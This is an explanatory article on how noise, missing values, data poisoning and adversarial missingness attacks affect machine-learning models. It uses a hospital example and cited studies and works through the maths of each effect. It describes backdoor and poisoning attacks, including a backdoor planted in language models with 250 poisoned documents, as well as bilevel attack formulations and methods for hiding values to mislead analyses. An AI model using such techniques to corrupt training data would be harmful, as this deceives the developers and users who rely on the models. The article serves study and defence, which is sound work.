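# Noisy and incomplete data in AI: effects on models, and use against data poisoning and overfitting

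## What are noisy data, incomplete data, data poisoning and overfitting?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. An algorithm adjusts internal numbers in the program, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, called the training data. Noisy data contain errors in their inputs or labels that are not meant to cause harm. Incomplete data lack some values, features or whole records. Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with training data to change what the trained model does. Overfitting occurs when a model fits peculiarities of its training data that do not hold for new data, and it is one way a bad record can cause a bad prediction.

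Developers also damage data on purpose. During training, they hide parts of images or blank out columns of a table so that the model depends less on any one example or feature. They do the same when testing a finished model, to find out how much damage to the data it can handle. A wrong value in a spreadsheet looks the same whether a clerk entered it by mistake or a developer or attacker put it there on purpose, but the consequences can differ greatly.

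An imaginary hospital wants a model to estimate how likely it is that an accident victim arriving at the emergency department has a severe brain injury. Each training record describes a past patient. Its features, or inputs, are what staff knew on arrival: age, blood pressure, alertness, and whether the patient takes blood thinners. Its label is the correct answer, "injured" or "not injured", as a radiologist later read it from a scan. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) covers a real version of this task, predicting serious injury from the emergency records of Bordeaux's university hospital.

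### Errors in inputs and errors in labels

Input noise is error in the features. For example, a nurse might type a blood pressure of 210 instead of 120, or a worn cuff might read ten points too high for everyone. Typing errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but the cuff's errors don't because they are always too high. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) lists the classical models of such errors: every feature has the same chance of being wrong, each has its own chance, or the errors are malicious.

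Label noise is error in the recorded answers, and researchers classify it by what the probability of a wrong label depends on. Let K be the number of possible labels, and let Tᵢⱼ be the probability that a case with true label i is recorded as j.

- **Uniform noise.** Every label has the same chance δ of being wrong, and all the wrong labels are equally likely, so Tᵢⱼ = δ/(K − 1) whenever i and j differ. A clerk who now and then hits a random key produces it.
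- **Class-dependent noise.** The chance depends on the true label and on nothing else. Radiologists might miss 15% of real injuries but raise a false alarm for only 1% of healthy patients.
- **Input-dependent noise.** The chance depends on the individual case. Small bleeds escape notice far more often than large ones, and no single table T can describe that.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) states these definitions formally. According to *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), input-dependent noise is the better model of real annotation mistakes. However, it is harder to simulate, and *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) found far fewer artificial versions of it in the literature.

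When label errors are spread uniformly, a model with enough data can still learn the true labels, provided the true label remains the most common one. With K possible labels and a fraction δ of them flipped, this holds when 1 − δ exceeds δ/(K − 1), which means δ must be below (K − 1)/K. That limit is one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten. Errors can do harm at lower rates if they are concentrated in certain places. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows this with 20% of labels flipped in several different arrangements. The most harmful flips created a false boundary between classes far from the true one, and they did damage at noise levels well below the limits for uniform and class-dependent noise. The percentage of wrong labels alone therefore predicts little about the harm to a model, even when the errors are accidental.

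### Gaps and the rules behind them

The missingness mechanism is the usually unknown rule that determines which values are missing. The standard classification of these mechanisms builds on the statistician Donald Rubin's 1976 work. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) writes this classification as formulas, where X is the complete data and R is the pattern of missing values.

Values are *missing completely at random* when the pattern does not depend on the data: P(R | X) = P(R). This happens, for example, when a disk failure wipes a random tenth of the blood-pressure readings. Values are *missing at random*, a rather misleading name, when the pattern depends only on recorded values: P(R | X) = P(R | observed part of X). An example is when staff test blood clotting in most patients over 65 but in few younger ones, and every record shows the patient's age. Values are *missing not at random*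 when the pattern depends on the missing values themselves, as when heavy drinkers leave the question about alcohol blank. Correcting for this requires a model of the mechanism, and as Catoire and colleagues note, nobody can check in practice whether such a model is valid.

A missing value can also help predict the outcome. In an example from the same paper, a patient with a brain injury may be unable to tell staff which medicines they take, so an empty medication field is evidence of an injury. A model can legitimately estimate either the general probability of injury, Pr(injury), which ignores the missing entry, or the higher probability Pr(injury | medication unrecorded), which takes it into account.

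Rubin's classification is hard to apply to this example. In the training records the outcome is known, so a gap that depends only on the outcome counts as missing at random. When a new patient arrives, the outcome is still unknown, so the same kind of gap no longer counts as missing at random. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) argues more generally that the classical definitions apply to a single dataset and do not distinguish between training and test data.

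### Overfitting

Training error is a model's average error on the records it learned from. Test error is its average error on records the developers kept out of training. Suppose the hospital's model errs on 1% of its training records and 14% of its test records. A gap like this, of 13 percentage points, is the usual sign of overfitting.

Label noise can easily produce such a gap. If a healthy 40-year-old is mislabelled "injured", a flexible model can bend its decision boundary, the line that separates the two answers, around that single record. Training error falls, but the model then wrongly classifies the next healthy patient with similar readings as injured. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages this kind of fitting.

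The gap reflects only peculiarities of the training data that the test records do not share. If radiologists missed the same kind of small bleed in both sets, the model can reproduce their mistake and show no gap. Random errors in the test labels also distort the gap. If 5% of the hospital's test labels were flipped, a perfect model would appear to be wrong on 5% of patients.

### What an attacker wants

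In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sort poisoning by the attacker's aim. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary patients. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify chosen inputs, such as the record of one named patient, without any special mark on them. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern or phrase the attacker has chosen. For example, an attacker might add training records that contain an odd admission code and always carry the label "not injured". The model then labels any patient whose record contains the code "not injured". Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

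Targeted and backdoor attacks aim to leave accuracy on ordinary data intact, so a low test error is not evidence that a model is free of them. Attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy are easier to notice, and they are harder to carry out than they seem. Known attacks of this kind on deep neural networks (models with many layers of parameters) had to alter a large part of the training set, and in 2022 Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether they could do significant harm in practice.

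Attackers may change labels, inputs or both. In a clean-label attack, they alter inputs so slightly that the labels remain correct and a human reviewer notices nothing wrong. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "model poisoning" for tampering with the training procedure rather than the data.

All these attacks share a mathematical form. The version below follows Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. An attacker may alter P of the N training examples, with P much smaller than N, by adding a change Δᵢ to example i. The attacker then has two problems to solve, one inside the other:

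Outer problem: choose Δ to minimise Σₜ ℓ(F(xₜ, θ(Δ)), aₜ)

Inner problem: θ(Δ) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here F(x, θ) is the model's output for input x with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss, a number that increases as the output gets further from the desired label. The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the hospital, unaware of the attack, finds the parameters that best fit the altered records. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for permitted changes to the records that will make the trained model give the chosen inputs xₜ the attacker's labels aₜ. In a backdoor attack, the inputs xₜ contain the trigger. To degrade the model's overall performance, the attacker instead maximises the loss on clean data.

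The two-level problem of choosing poison and training a model on it can't be solved exactly for large networks, because each trial change requires retraining. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure as alternating between training a model on the poisoned set and using the result to adjust the poison. Simpler backdoor attacks skip the search and add a trigger to the records by a fixed rule. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats these attacks as rough solutions to the same problem.

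Random noise also changes the trained model through the inner problem, but nobody has solved an outer problem to decide where the noise falls. Early experiments that Cinà and colleagues review showed that, even for label flipping, the crudest attack, random flips can be far less harmful than the worst ones. Finding the most harmful set of flips is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, so attackers use good approximations.

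### The contamination model

Statisticians have a description of bad data that leaves the cause open. In the contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the data come from the mixture

(1 − α)D + αE

where D is the distribution of interest, E is some other distribution and α is the share of the data that comes from E. In Huber's original version, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) recounts, D was a normal distribution, α was known and E was unknown. The causes behind E can range from a curator's slips to a poisoning attack, as Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, points out.

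The formula leaves out whether the errors are mostly in the same direction, which affects how far they move an average. Suppose the hospital averages 10,000 blood-pressure readings and α is 1%, so 100 readings are wrong. If the errors are independent, typically 30 points in size and as often too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the average moves by about 30 × √100 / 10,000 = 0.03 points. An attacker who raises the same 100 readings by 30 points each moves it by 30 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.3 points, ten times as far. With n readings, the attacker moves the average about √(αn) times as far as independent errors do. This ratio grows with the dataset and reaches 100 at a million readings. A worn cuff that adds 30 points to 100 patients' readings moves the average as far as the attacker does.

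By moving one reading far enough from the rest, an attacker can shift an average by any amount, as Kamath observes. The median, or middle value, is harder to shift. If the data are normally distributed and the fraction of bad readings, α, is below one third, the median's error stays, with high probability, within a constant multiple of 1/√n + α, where n is the number of readings. This holds no matter who picks the bad readings or how. In more complicated models, a small α does not by itself prevent an attack. In 2025, researchers planted a backdoor in language models using only 250 poisoned documents.

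Huber's formula fixes E before anyone draws the data. A stronger attacker reads the records before deciding what to corrupt. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, call the first attacker oblivious and the second adaptive. For attackers who add records, they prove that any algorithm that withstands an oblivious attacker can be made to withstand an adaptive one by collecting a larger dataset and running the algorithm on a random part of it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) extends this result to attackers who remove records. The extra data can matter. For testing hypotheses about an average, *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) reports sharp separations between the two kinds of attacker.

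Both attackers in these theorems choose how to corrupt the data. The equivalence does not extend to independent random errors, which Blanc and colleagues exclude at the outset as more benign.

Attackers can also make data incomplete. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) formalises an attacker who inspects a dataset and replaces chosen records with blanks, so the data are missing not at random. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all of the literature on poisoning language models deals with inserted or substituted text, and they call for research on deletion.

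### Training, testing and inference

Corrupted data can enter at three points, and people often quote a result about one of them as if it covered the others.

Corrupting data during training changes the model's parameters. This is why poisoning works and why developers use data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies or mixtures of the examples. Borgnia and colleagues describe cutout, which erases random patches of an image, and mixup, which blends two examples and their labels. During testing, the parameters stay fixed, and a tester adds noise or gaps to the inputs to see how far accuracy drops. A model that passes has handled that kind of noise, but it may still contain a backdoor.

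At inference, when the model is applied to new cases, the corruption is in the new patient's data, such as an empty medication field, a bad reading or the trigger for a backdoor attack. A backdoor attack involves both training and inference, because the attacker corrupts the training data and later presents the trigger to the trained model. The stage also affects how missing values can be handled. Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values and pools the results. Catoire and colleagues explain that developers can use it while they build and validate a model, but generally not when a single new patient with missing values needs a prediction.

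Whether deliberate noise can protect a model from attackers depends on when resistance to random errors also protects against errors an attacker chooses. A median resists both kinds of error, but an average resists only random ones. No short calculation settles this for neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments with particular attacks and proofs about particular training procedures.

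## How do noise and missing values skew a model's outputs?

Short calculations on a simple model show how errors and missing values change its predictions. Some of the damage is systematic. For example, random errors in a feature can pull all of a model's predictions towards the average, and collecting more records does not correct this.

### Noise in the inputs

Suppose an outcome y equals 2x plus some random variation, where the feature x has mean 0 and variance 1. The hospital's instruments do not capture x exactly. They record w = x + u, where u is an error with mean 0 and variance 0.25 that has nothing to do with x or y. Least squares, the usual method for fitting a line, then gives

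slope = Cov(w, y) / Var(w) = 2 Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)) = 2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6

The error is unrelated to the outcome, so it leaves the numerator unchanged but increases the denominator. The fitted slope is 20% too small, and more data only brings the estimate closer to 1.6. The slope shrinks because unusually high readings are, on average, partly the result of upward errors, so the patients with those readings have less extreme true values and outcomes than the readings suggest.

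Whether the smaller slope hurts predictions depends on the readings at inference. If new readings are as noisy as the old ones, 1.6 is the best slope. Excluding the outcome's own random variation, a slope of 1.6 gives an average squared error of 0.4² × 1 + 1.6² × 0.25 = 0.8, while the true slope of 2 would give 2² × 0.25 = 1. If the hospital buys accurate instruments, the old model underestimates, predicting 3.2 instead of 4 for a patient two units above the mean. Developers sometimes add input noise on purpose because this shrinkage can act as a useful penalty on large weights.

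Noise in one feature also distorts the weights of others. Let z be a second feature with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with x, but no effect of its own on y. With exact measurements of x, least squares gives x a weight of 2 and z a weight of 0. With the noisy measurements, the weights become 1.44 and 0.34, because z supplies some of the information about x that the noise hides. The predictions are reasonable, but anyone who reads the weights as an explanation will wrongly conclude that z matters.

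Other errors don't bias the slope. If a blood pressure cuff reads ten points too high for everyone, only the line's starting height changes, which is harmless unless the cuff is replaced. Random errors in a numerical outcome make the slope less precise but don't shrink it. Errors have different effects when the outcome is a class, such as "injured" or "not injured".

### Errors in the labels

Let p be the true probability of injury for patients with a given set of features. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, a model learns q, the probability that the record of such a patient carries the label "injured". If every label flips with the same probability δ, then

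q = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p) = δ + (1 − 2δ)p

If each binary label is flipped with probability δ, a true probability p becomes q = (1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p) in the noisy data. As long as δ is below one half, q exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does, so the ideal decision boundary doesn't move, but the probabilities change. With δ = 0.2, a true risk of 90% becomes 74%, and one of 2% becomes 21%. A hospital that scans every patient whose estimated risk is above 10% would scan everyone, since no estimate can fall below 20%.

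Label errors in one direction shift a model's decision boundary. If radiologists miss 40% of injuries and never raise a false alarm, a patient whose true probability of injury is p has a 0.6p probability of being recorded as injured. A model trained on those records predicts "injured" only when 0.6p exceeds 0.5, so p must exceed about 0.83. For a patient with a 70% chance of injury, it estimates 42% and predicts "not injured". A hospital that knew the miss rate could correct the boundary by lowering the threshold to 0.3. However, it generally can't determine that rate from the records alone, because a low number of recorded injuries could mean either that radiologists miss many or that few patients have one.

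Common performance measures may not reflect this distortion. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Multiplying every probability by 0.6 doesn't change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same even though the model misses more injuries.

Label errors that cluster in one group of records can also damage the ranking. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built SAVAGE, a program that searches for the most harmful realistic errors in a training set. It may affect only a set share of the rows, and it describes error patterns as readable rules about which records go wrong. On a dataset for predicting which employees will resign, label errors in 25% of the rows pushed the AUROC below 0.45, worse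 than guessing, for every automated data-cleaning tool tested. Leaving out whole records had the same effect at the 25% limit, but missing values needed a limit of about 50% to do comparable damage. According to Zhu and colleagues, this is because wrong labels and absent records disturb the relationship between features and labels more than missing values do.

Zhu and colleagues also compared SAVAGE with other ways of corrupting data, using logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The worst of 100 random corruptions of 10% of the data left the AUROC at 0.85. Two published poisoning attacks that corrupted the same share of the data lowered it to 0.83 and 0.79, and SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58.

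### Dropping records and filling gaps

The values 1 to 10 have a mean of 5.5. If the top three are missing, dropping the incomplete records leaves 1 to 7, with a mean of 4. Mean imputation fills each gap with the average of the remaining values, so the mean stays at 4 and the data look less varied than they are.

Regression imputation predicts each missing value from other columns. Suppose one column holds the numbers 1 to 10 with the last three missing, and a second column, with no gaps, holds the same numbers with neighbours swapped: 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. A line fitted to the seven complete rows fills the gaps with 6.3, 8.7 and 7.9, where the true values are 8, 9 and 10.

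| Treatment of the gaps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No values hidden | 5.5 | 8.25 |
| Drop incomplete records | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Fill in the mean | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Fill in by regression | 5.1 | 5.9 |

Regression corrects most of the error in the mean, but some remains because hiding the largest values also removes the rows that would have pulled the fitted line upwards. The line's slope is 0.80 instead of the 0.94 that all ten rows would give. If the gaps had depended only on the second column, the values would have been missing at random, and regression would recover the correct mean given enough data and a truly linear relationship.

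Dropping records does less harm than the example suggests when the goal is to predict an outcome from features. In *Exploiting the Data Gap*, a paper on attacks through missing data, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) show that as the dataset grows, training on complete records becomes equivalent to training on all records, each weighted by its probability of being complete. A patient whose records are complete 90% of the time counts nine times as much as one whose records are complete 10% of the time. If that probability depends only on the features, the training data contains fewer patients of some kinds, but their outcomes are still typical of their kind, so a model of the right form learns the correct relationship.

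Weighting records differently depending on the outcome distorts the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have a brain injury, and the medication field is blank for 60 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Dropping the incomplete records gives them zero weight and leaves 40 injured patients among 850, so the injury rate appears to be 4.7% instead of 10%.

Studies of real data disagree about how much the missingness mechanism matters. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) used the records of 886 children on ventilators in intensive care. They filled the existing gaps to obtain a complete dataset, then removed values under five mechanisms and in three amounts, producing 300 test datasets for each predicted outcome. Of the filling methods, carrying the last measured value forward came closest to the removed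 values and generally gave the best predictions, although its average advantage was only 1.28%. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the mechanism did.

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect from the mechanism that determines which values go missing. On a diabetes dataset with 905 rows, a model had an F1 score of 0.95 without missing values. F1 combines the share of true cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. An earlier benchmark with hand-written rules for missing values had reported scores of 0.88 with 10% of rows affected and 0.87 with 30%. Using SAVAGE, Zhu and colleagues found a rule that lowered the score to 0.81 with 10% of rows affected and 0.36 with 30%. The rule hid values for patients who had diabetes, at most two pregnancies and no family history of the disease.

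Differences in design probably explain much of the disagreement. Digitale and colleagues removed values from the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test records, so the same rule determined the gaps in both. In the diabetes experiment, the gaps depended on the diagnosis in the training data but were random in the test data. A model can often cope with an unusual rule for which values are missing if the rule stays the same, but it does much worse when the rule changes between training and use.

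The worst rules hurt some filling methods more than others. In a test on predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, SAVAGE could put gaps in up to half the rows. The AUROC of a logistic regression fell to 0.39 with mean filling, 0.53 with repeated regression filling and 0.67 with filling from similar records. Randomly chosen rules left all three at about 0.8. Median filling did worse than mean filling throughout, even though a median resists corrupted values better. In a yes-or-no column, hiding some entries can switch the median from 1 to 0, while the mean moves only a little.

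Missing values can also invalidate a model's uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction gives a range for each prediction, with a guarantee that the range contains the true value in, say, 95% of cases. When SAVAGE hid values in about a fifth of the training rows, the ranges contained the true value in only 92% of cases. A version designed for missing data achieved only 89%, because its guarantee requires the gaps to be unrelated to the outcome once the features are known.

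Systematic gaps are normal, though such rules are extreme. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables, using the other columns to predict which entries would be blank. The predictions reached an F1 score above 0.9 in 91% of the incomplete columns. Values in those columns were therefore not missing completely at random, but the result cannot show whether the gaps also depend on the missing values themselves.

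In many clinical datasets, the choice of filling method makes little difference to how a model ranks patients. *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, a study of drug-resistant infections, reports an AUROC of 0.835 with regression-style filling, 0.834 with median filling and 0.817 when the researchers dropped incomplete records. Dropping records changes both the number and the mix of patients, so the study does not attribute the lower figure to a single cause. In the simulations in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, the AUROC stayed near 0.75 with every method, whether 20% or 50% of the data were missing. Because AUROC measures only ranking, neither result shows that the estimated probabilities were right, as the example of missed injuries illustrates.

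### When a gap carries information

In the example with 1,000 emergency patients, the medication field is blank for 150, of whom 60 are injured. The risk of injury is 40% when the field is blank and 4.7% when it is filled in. A model can learn this difference if developers add a missingness indicator, a feature that equals 1 when a value is absent and 0 when it is present. Some tree-based models can learn it without an indicator by sending records with a blank down whichever branch reduces the error most.

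Whether a patient had a blood test often carries information about their condition, because doctors order tests when they are worried. In *Preserving Informative Presence*, Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. Their data covered 6,039 hospital stays in South Korea, 217 of which included such an event. Lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, was missing for more than 80% of the patients without an event and 7% of those with one.

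The model normally fills a gap with the patient's last value or, if there is none, a normal value, and it reached an AUROC of 0.918 this way. When Sim and colleagues instead filled the gaps with random values near the average of the recorded results, the AUROC fell to about 0.88. At a setting that caught 80% of the events, false alarms rose from 14.5% to 21.7% of uneventful cases. With MICE, a widely used method that repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others, the AUROC was 0.827, lower than the 0.896 the model achieved with only age and vital signs and no laboratory results.

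These averages come from patients whose doctors had a reason to test them, so using them to fill in missing results makes untested patients look sicker than they are. A normal value is closer to what the doctor presumably believed when deciding against the test. However, the comparison also favours normal values because the model was built around them, and the other methods gave it unfamiliar patterns of input. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the model. A separate experiment gives cleaner evidence. It compared two new models that used the same vital signs and age, one of which also received an indicator for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, without the results. The indicator raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849.

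The meaning of a missing test result depends on when staff order the test, which differs between hospitals. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* describes a model that predicts kidney damage after an injection of contrast dye. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was missing for 44.3% of patients at the site where the researchers developed the model and for 82.6% at a second site. At the first site, 12.3% of patients with a measurement and 10.0% of those without one developed kidney damage. At the second, the figures were 20.9% and 14.7%. A model that had learned the link between a missing HbA1c and kidney damage at the first site would have misjudged that link at the second. The same can happen within one hospital if it starts to order a test routinely.

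### Losing a feature at inference

A model may also lose a feature after training, when a sensor fails or a clinic does not offer a test. In the earlier example, the outcome is 2x plus random variation, and z has a correlation of 0.6 with x but no effect of its own. A model trained on exact data gives all its weight to x. If the instrument for x breaks and the software fills in its mean of 0, the model predicts 0 for every patient. Its average squared error, again excluding the outcome's random variation, rises from 0 to 4.

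Regression filling estimates the missing x as 0.6z, so the prediction becomes 1.2z and the error 4 × (1 − 0.6²) = 2.56. For a patient with z = 1.5, the prediction is 1.8, compared with 0 under mean filling. Mean filling makes every patient with a missing reading look average, including the sickest. Software that fills a missing blood pressure with zero can do worse than either method, since no living patient has a blood pressure of zero. Developers can prepare a model for missing values by deleting features during training.

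Some models give no answer when a required value is missing. PREDICT v3, a tool that estimates survival in early breast cancer, could not produce an estimate for 23.8% to 25.8% of the patients in one dataset, according to *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*. The machine-learning models in the same study could still make predictions for these patients. A doctor who gets no estimate knows that something is missing, but a model that fills gaps without flagging them can return a poor estimate that the doctor may not recognize as poor.

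In *Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development*, one model for predicting liver cancer in people with hepatitis B detected 83% of the cancers among patients with no missing features. This fell to 72% when the group included patients with one missing feature and 63% when it included patients with up to four. The 83% estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 54% to 100%), and the groups contain different patients, so the missing features may not account for the whole decline.

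One solution is to leave out features that clinics often lack. In the kidney study, a model with four routinely available features had an AUROC of 0.832 at the second hospital, slightly better than the full eight-feature model's 0.819. But *Overcoming Missing Data*, a review of 51 studies of heart-risk models for people with type 2 diabetes, points out that researchers have paid more attention to missing values in development data than to missing values during validation and use.

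### An attacker who only withholds values

In an adversarial missingness attack, the attacker only hides some of the training values. Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues introduced the idea in *Deception by Omission* (2023), with a dishonest data provider in mind. If sensors cryptographically sign their readings before the provider receives them, the provider can't alter a reading without invalidating its signature, or invent one without forging a signature, which is practically impossible. But the provider can leave an entry blank without a signature, and blanks are so common that they attract little suspicion. A provider of medical records could be in a similar position if auditors are likely to discover false entries.

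The victim cannot in general work out the attacker's rule from the data. The values 1 to 7 and three blanks may be the numbers 1 to 10 with the top three hidden, or numbers between 1 and 7 with three random gaps. In 2008, Molenberghs and colleagues proved more generally that for every model in which values are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. Most analysts make the more convenient assumption that values are missing at random. The 2024 paper by Koyuncu and colleagues repeats a handbook's claim that 99% do so, directly or indirectly.

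The 2023 attack targets causal structure learning, in which an algorithm infers which variables cause which others and draws a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The attacker wants to remove one arrow. The false graph must still describe the data well enough to pass an audit, and the attacker must not hide so much data that the victim rejects the dataset.

A technique called rejection sampling achieves this in theory. The attacker chooses a false distribution in which the two variables are unrelated, and leaves each record visible with a probability proportional to

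(probability of the record under the false distribution) / (probability under the true one)

Suppose two yes-or-no variables agree in 800 of 1,000 records, with 400 "yes, yes" and 400 "no, no", and disagree in 100 records each way. To make the variables look independent, an attacker hides both values in three quarters of the agreeing records of each kind and leaves the rest of the data intact. The victim then sees 100 complete records of each combination. Koyuncu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method makes the attacker's false model a best fit for a victim who assumes that values are missing at random. The method can leave many gaps, in this example 600 pairs out of 1,000, so they also trained a neural network to choose which values to remove, with the aim of hiding fewer.

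In a simulation with three variables, the network hid 27% of all values and removed the chosen arrow in every run, against every algorithm tested. Deleting the same amount at random never removed it. On a real dataset with 11 variables and 853 samples, the network hid 13.9% of the values. Its attack success rate against MissDAG, an algorithm designed for incomplete data, was 70% to 95%, depending on the algorithm's starting point, compared with 15% to 50% for random deletion.

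Other results were weaker. In a simulation with six variables, rejection sampling hid two of them in 70% of the rows. It always succeeded against MissDAG, but from some starting points, random deletion on that scale also succeeded every time. Against another algorithm, MissPC, rejection sampling succeeded in only 5% of runs. The researchers tested no defences and left open the question of how to defend against the attack.

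### The attack on three common remedies

The 2024 attack by Koyuncu and colleagues targets ordinary regression models and victims who drop incomplete records or fill in missing values with the mean or by regression. The attacker wants an important feature to look irrelevant. Analysts usually judge a feature's relevance by its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one in the data if the feature's true weight were zero. They call a feature significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the attack succeeds if it pushes the average p-value above 0.05.

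The attack solves the usual two-level problem of data poisoning. The inner problem is the victim's training, including the remedy for missing values. In the outer problem, the attacker adjusts a small neural network that sets each record's probability of losing the target value, trying to bring the victim's weights close to the chosen false ones with as few gaps as possible. Searching through every possible set of gaps would take far too long, so the researchers derived smooth approximations of the three remedies, which let them adjust the network step by step, as in ordinary neural network training. The attacker must know the data, the type of model and the remedy.

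In an artificial example with two features, an attack that hid one feature in 8.4% of the records turned the decision boundary so that the model no longer used that feature. The feature's p-value rose to 0.688, while accuracy fell only from 83.6% to 83.1%. On four real datasets, the attack made the target feature insignificant every time the victim used the method for handling missing values that the attacker had prepared for, whereas randomly deleting the same amount of data never did.

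Most of the attacks needed gaps in 4.5% to 18.1% of the target feature's values. The abstract gives a figure of less than 20%, but two attacks on a dataset of California house prices needed more. One needed 40.2% when the victim dropped incomplete records, and the other needed 41.1% when the victim filled the gaps by regression. Filling gaps with the mean was the easiest remedy to exploit, and the attack on it needed 18.1% on the same data.

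Checking a model's accuracy would catch some of these attacks. On the wine-quality data, accuracy stayed at about 72%, so a check on clean test data would not have revealed the attack. On the house-price data, hiding the effect of an area's median income raised the prediction error from 0.42 to about 0.59. An attacker can hide a feature's importance without making predictions noticeably worse only if the other features can largely replace it.

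Some attacks were weaker when the attacker guessed the wrong remedy. Rules designed for mean filling failed against victims who dropped records in two of the three datasets where the researchers tested this combination. MICE was the most robust remedy. It kept the target feature significant in the house-price and wine data. It did not do so in a German credit dataset or, under the attack designed for dropped records, in a diabetes dataset. The researchers used only one set of filled-in values from MICE, and they note that pooling several, as its designers intended, could make the attacks less effective.

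### Defences and their limits

No defence designed for these attacks existed in 2024, so Koyuncu and colleagues tested two developed against inserted records. Both use data valuation, which scores each training record by its usefulness on a clean validation set, and discard the lowest-scoring records. On the house-price data, one method, KNN Shapley, made the target feature significant again after discarding 30% of the records, but the model's weights were still six to seven times closer to the attacker's false weights than to the true ones. On the wine data, the other method, LAVA, discarded half of the records and still left the p-value near 0.1.

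The researchers also suggest modelling the data and the missingness mechanism together. They expect such methods to offer some protection, but each needs an assumption that the data cannot confirm, and an attacker who knows the assumption can violate it. One such assumption is that gaps in different columns are independent once the complete values are known.

Later theoretical work examines what any method could achieve. *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random* (2024) studies data in which most gaps are random but a share ε of the data follows some other rule. If each value in the random part is visible with probability q, the effective level of contamination is ε / (q(1 − ε)). With ε = 10%, this is about 14% when q = 0.8 and 28% when q = 0.4. Random gaps therefore make a dataset more vulnerable to deliberate ones, because fewer uncontaminated values remain to outweigh the effect.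 *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values* (2025) examines an estimator that tolerates some departure from random gaps, including gaps that an attacker chooses after seeing the data. It leaves open the best accuracy that any method can reach against such an attacker.

In *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025) study linear regression when an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and hide up to a share η of each feature's values. They prove that the smallest achievable error is the same, up to a constant factor, as when the attacker replaces values with false ones, even though the victim can see which values are missing. They also prove that this error does not shrink to zero, however large the dataset becomes.

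The proof starts with two possible sets of true weights. It pairs each record that the first set could produce with one that the second could produce, so that each feature differs in only a small share of the pairs. The attacker hides exactly the values that differ. The two datasets then look identical, so no method can tell which weights are the true ones.

The more features a dataset has, the smaller the fraction of each feature's values an attacker needs to hide. With 100 features, hiding 1% of each is enough to put a gap in every record, so a victim who drops incomplete records has no data left. Better methods tolerate more missing values, but once the hidden fraction η reaches 7/√d, where d is the number of features, no method can reliably improve on setting all the weights to zero by more than a constant factor. For 10,000 features, that threshold is 7%. The theorem assumes independent,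 normally distributed features and considers the worst case over all true weights of a given overall size, so a particular real dataset may be harder to attack.

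## Why does training on deliberately corrupted inputs reduce overfitting?

Developers also deliberately hide and distort training data to keep a model from memorising individual records. Large neural networks can memorise records even when the labels are meaningless. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on standard image collections with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce those labels perfectly. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result on three image collections. With ten possible labels, such a network is right about every training image but only a tenth of new ones, so the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points. The same kinds of network do well on real labels, so something other than a limited capacity to memorise protects them from overfitting in ordinary use.

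### Simple patterns before random labels

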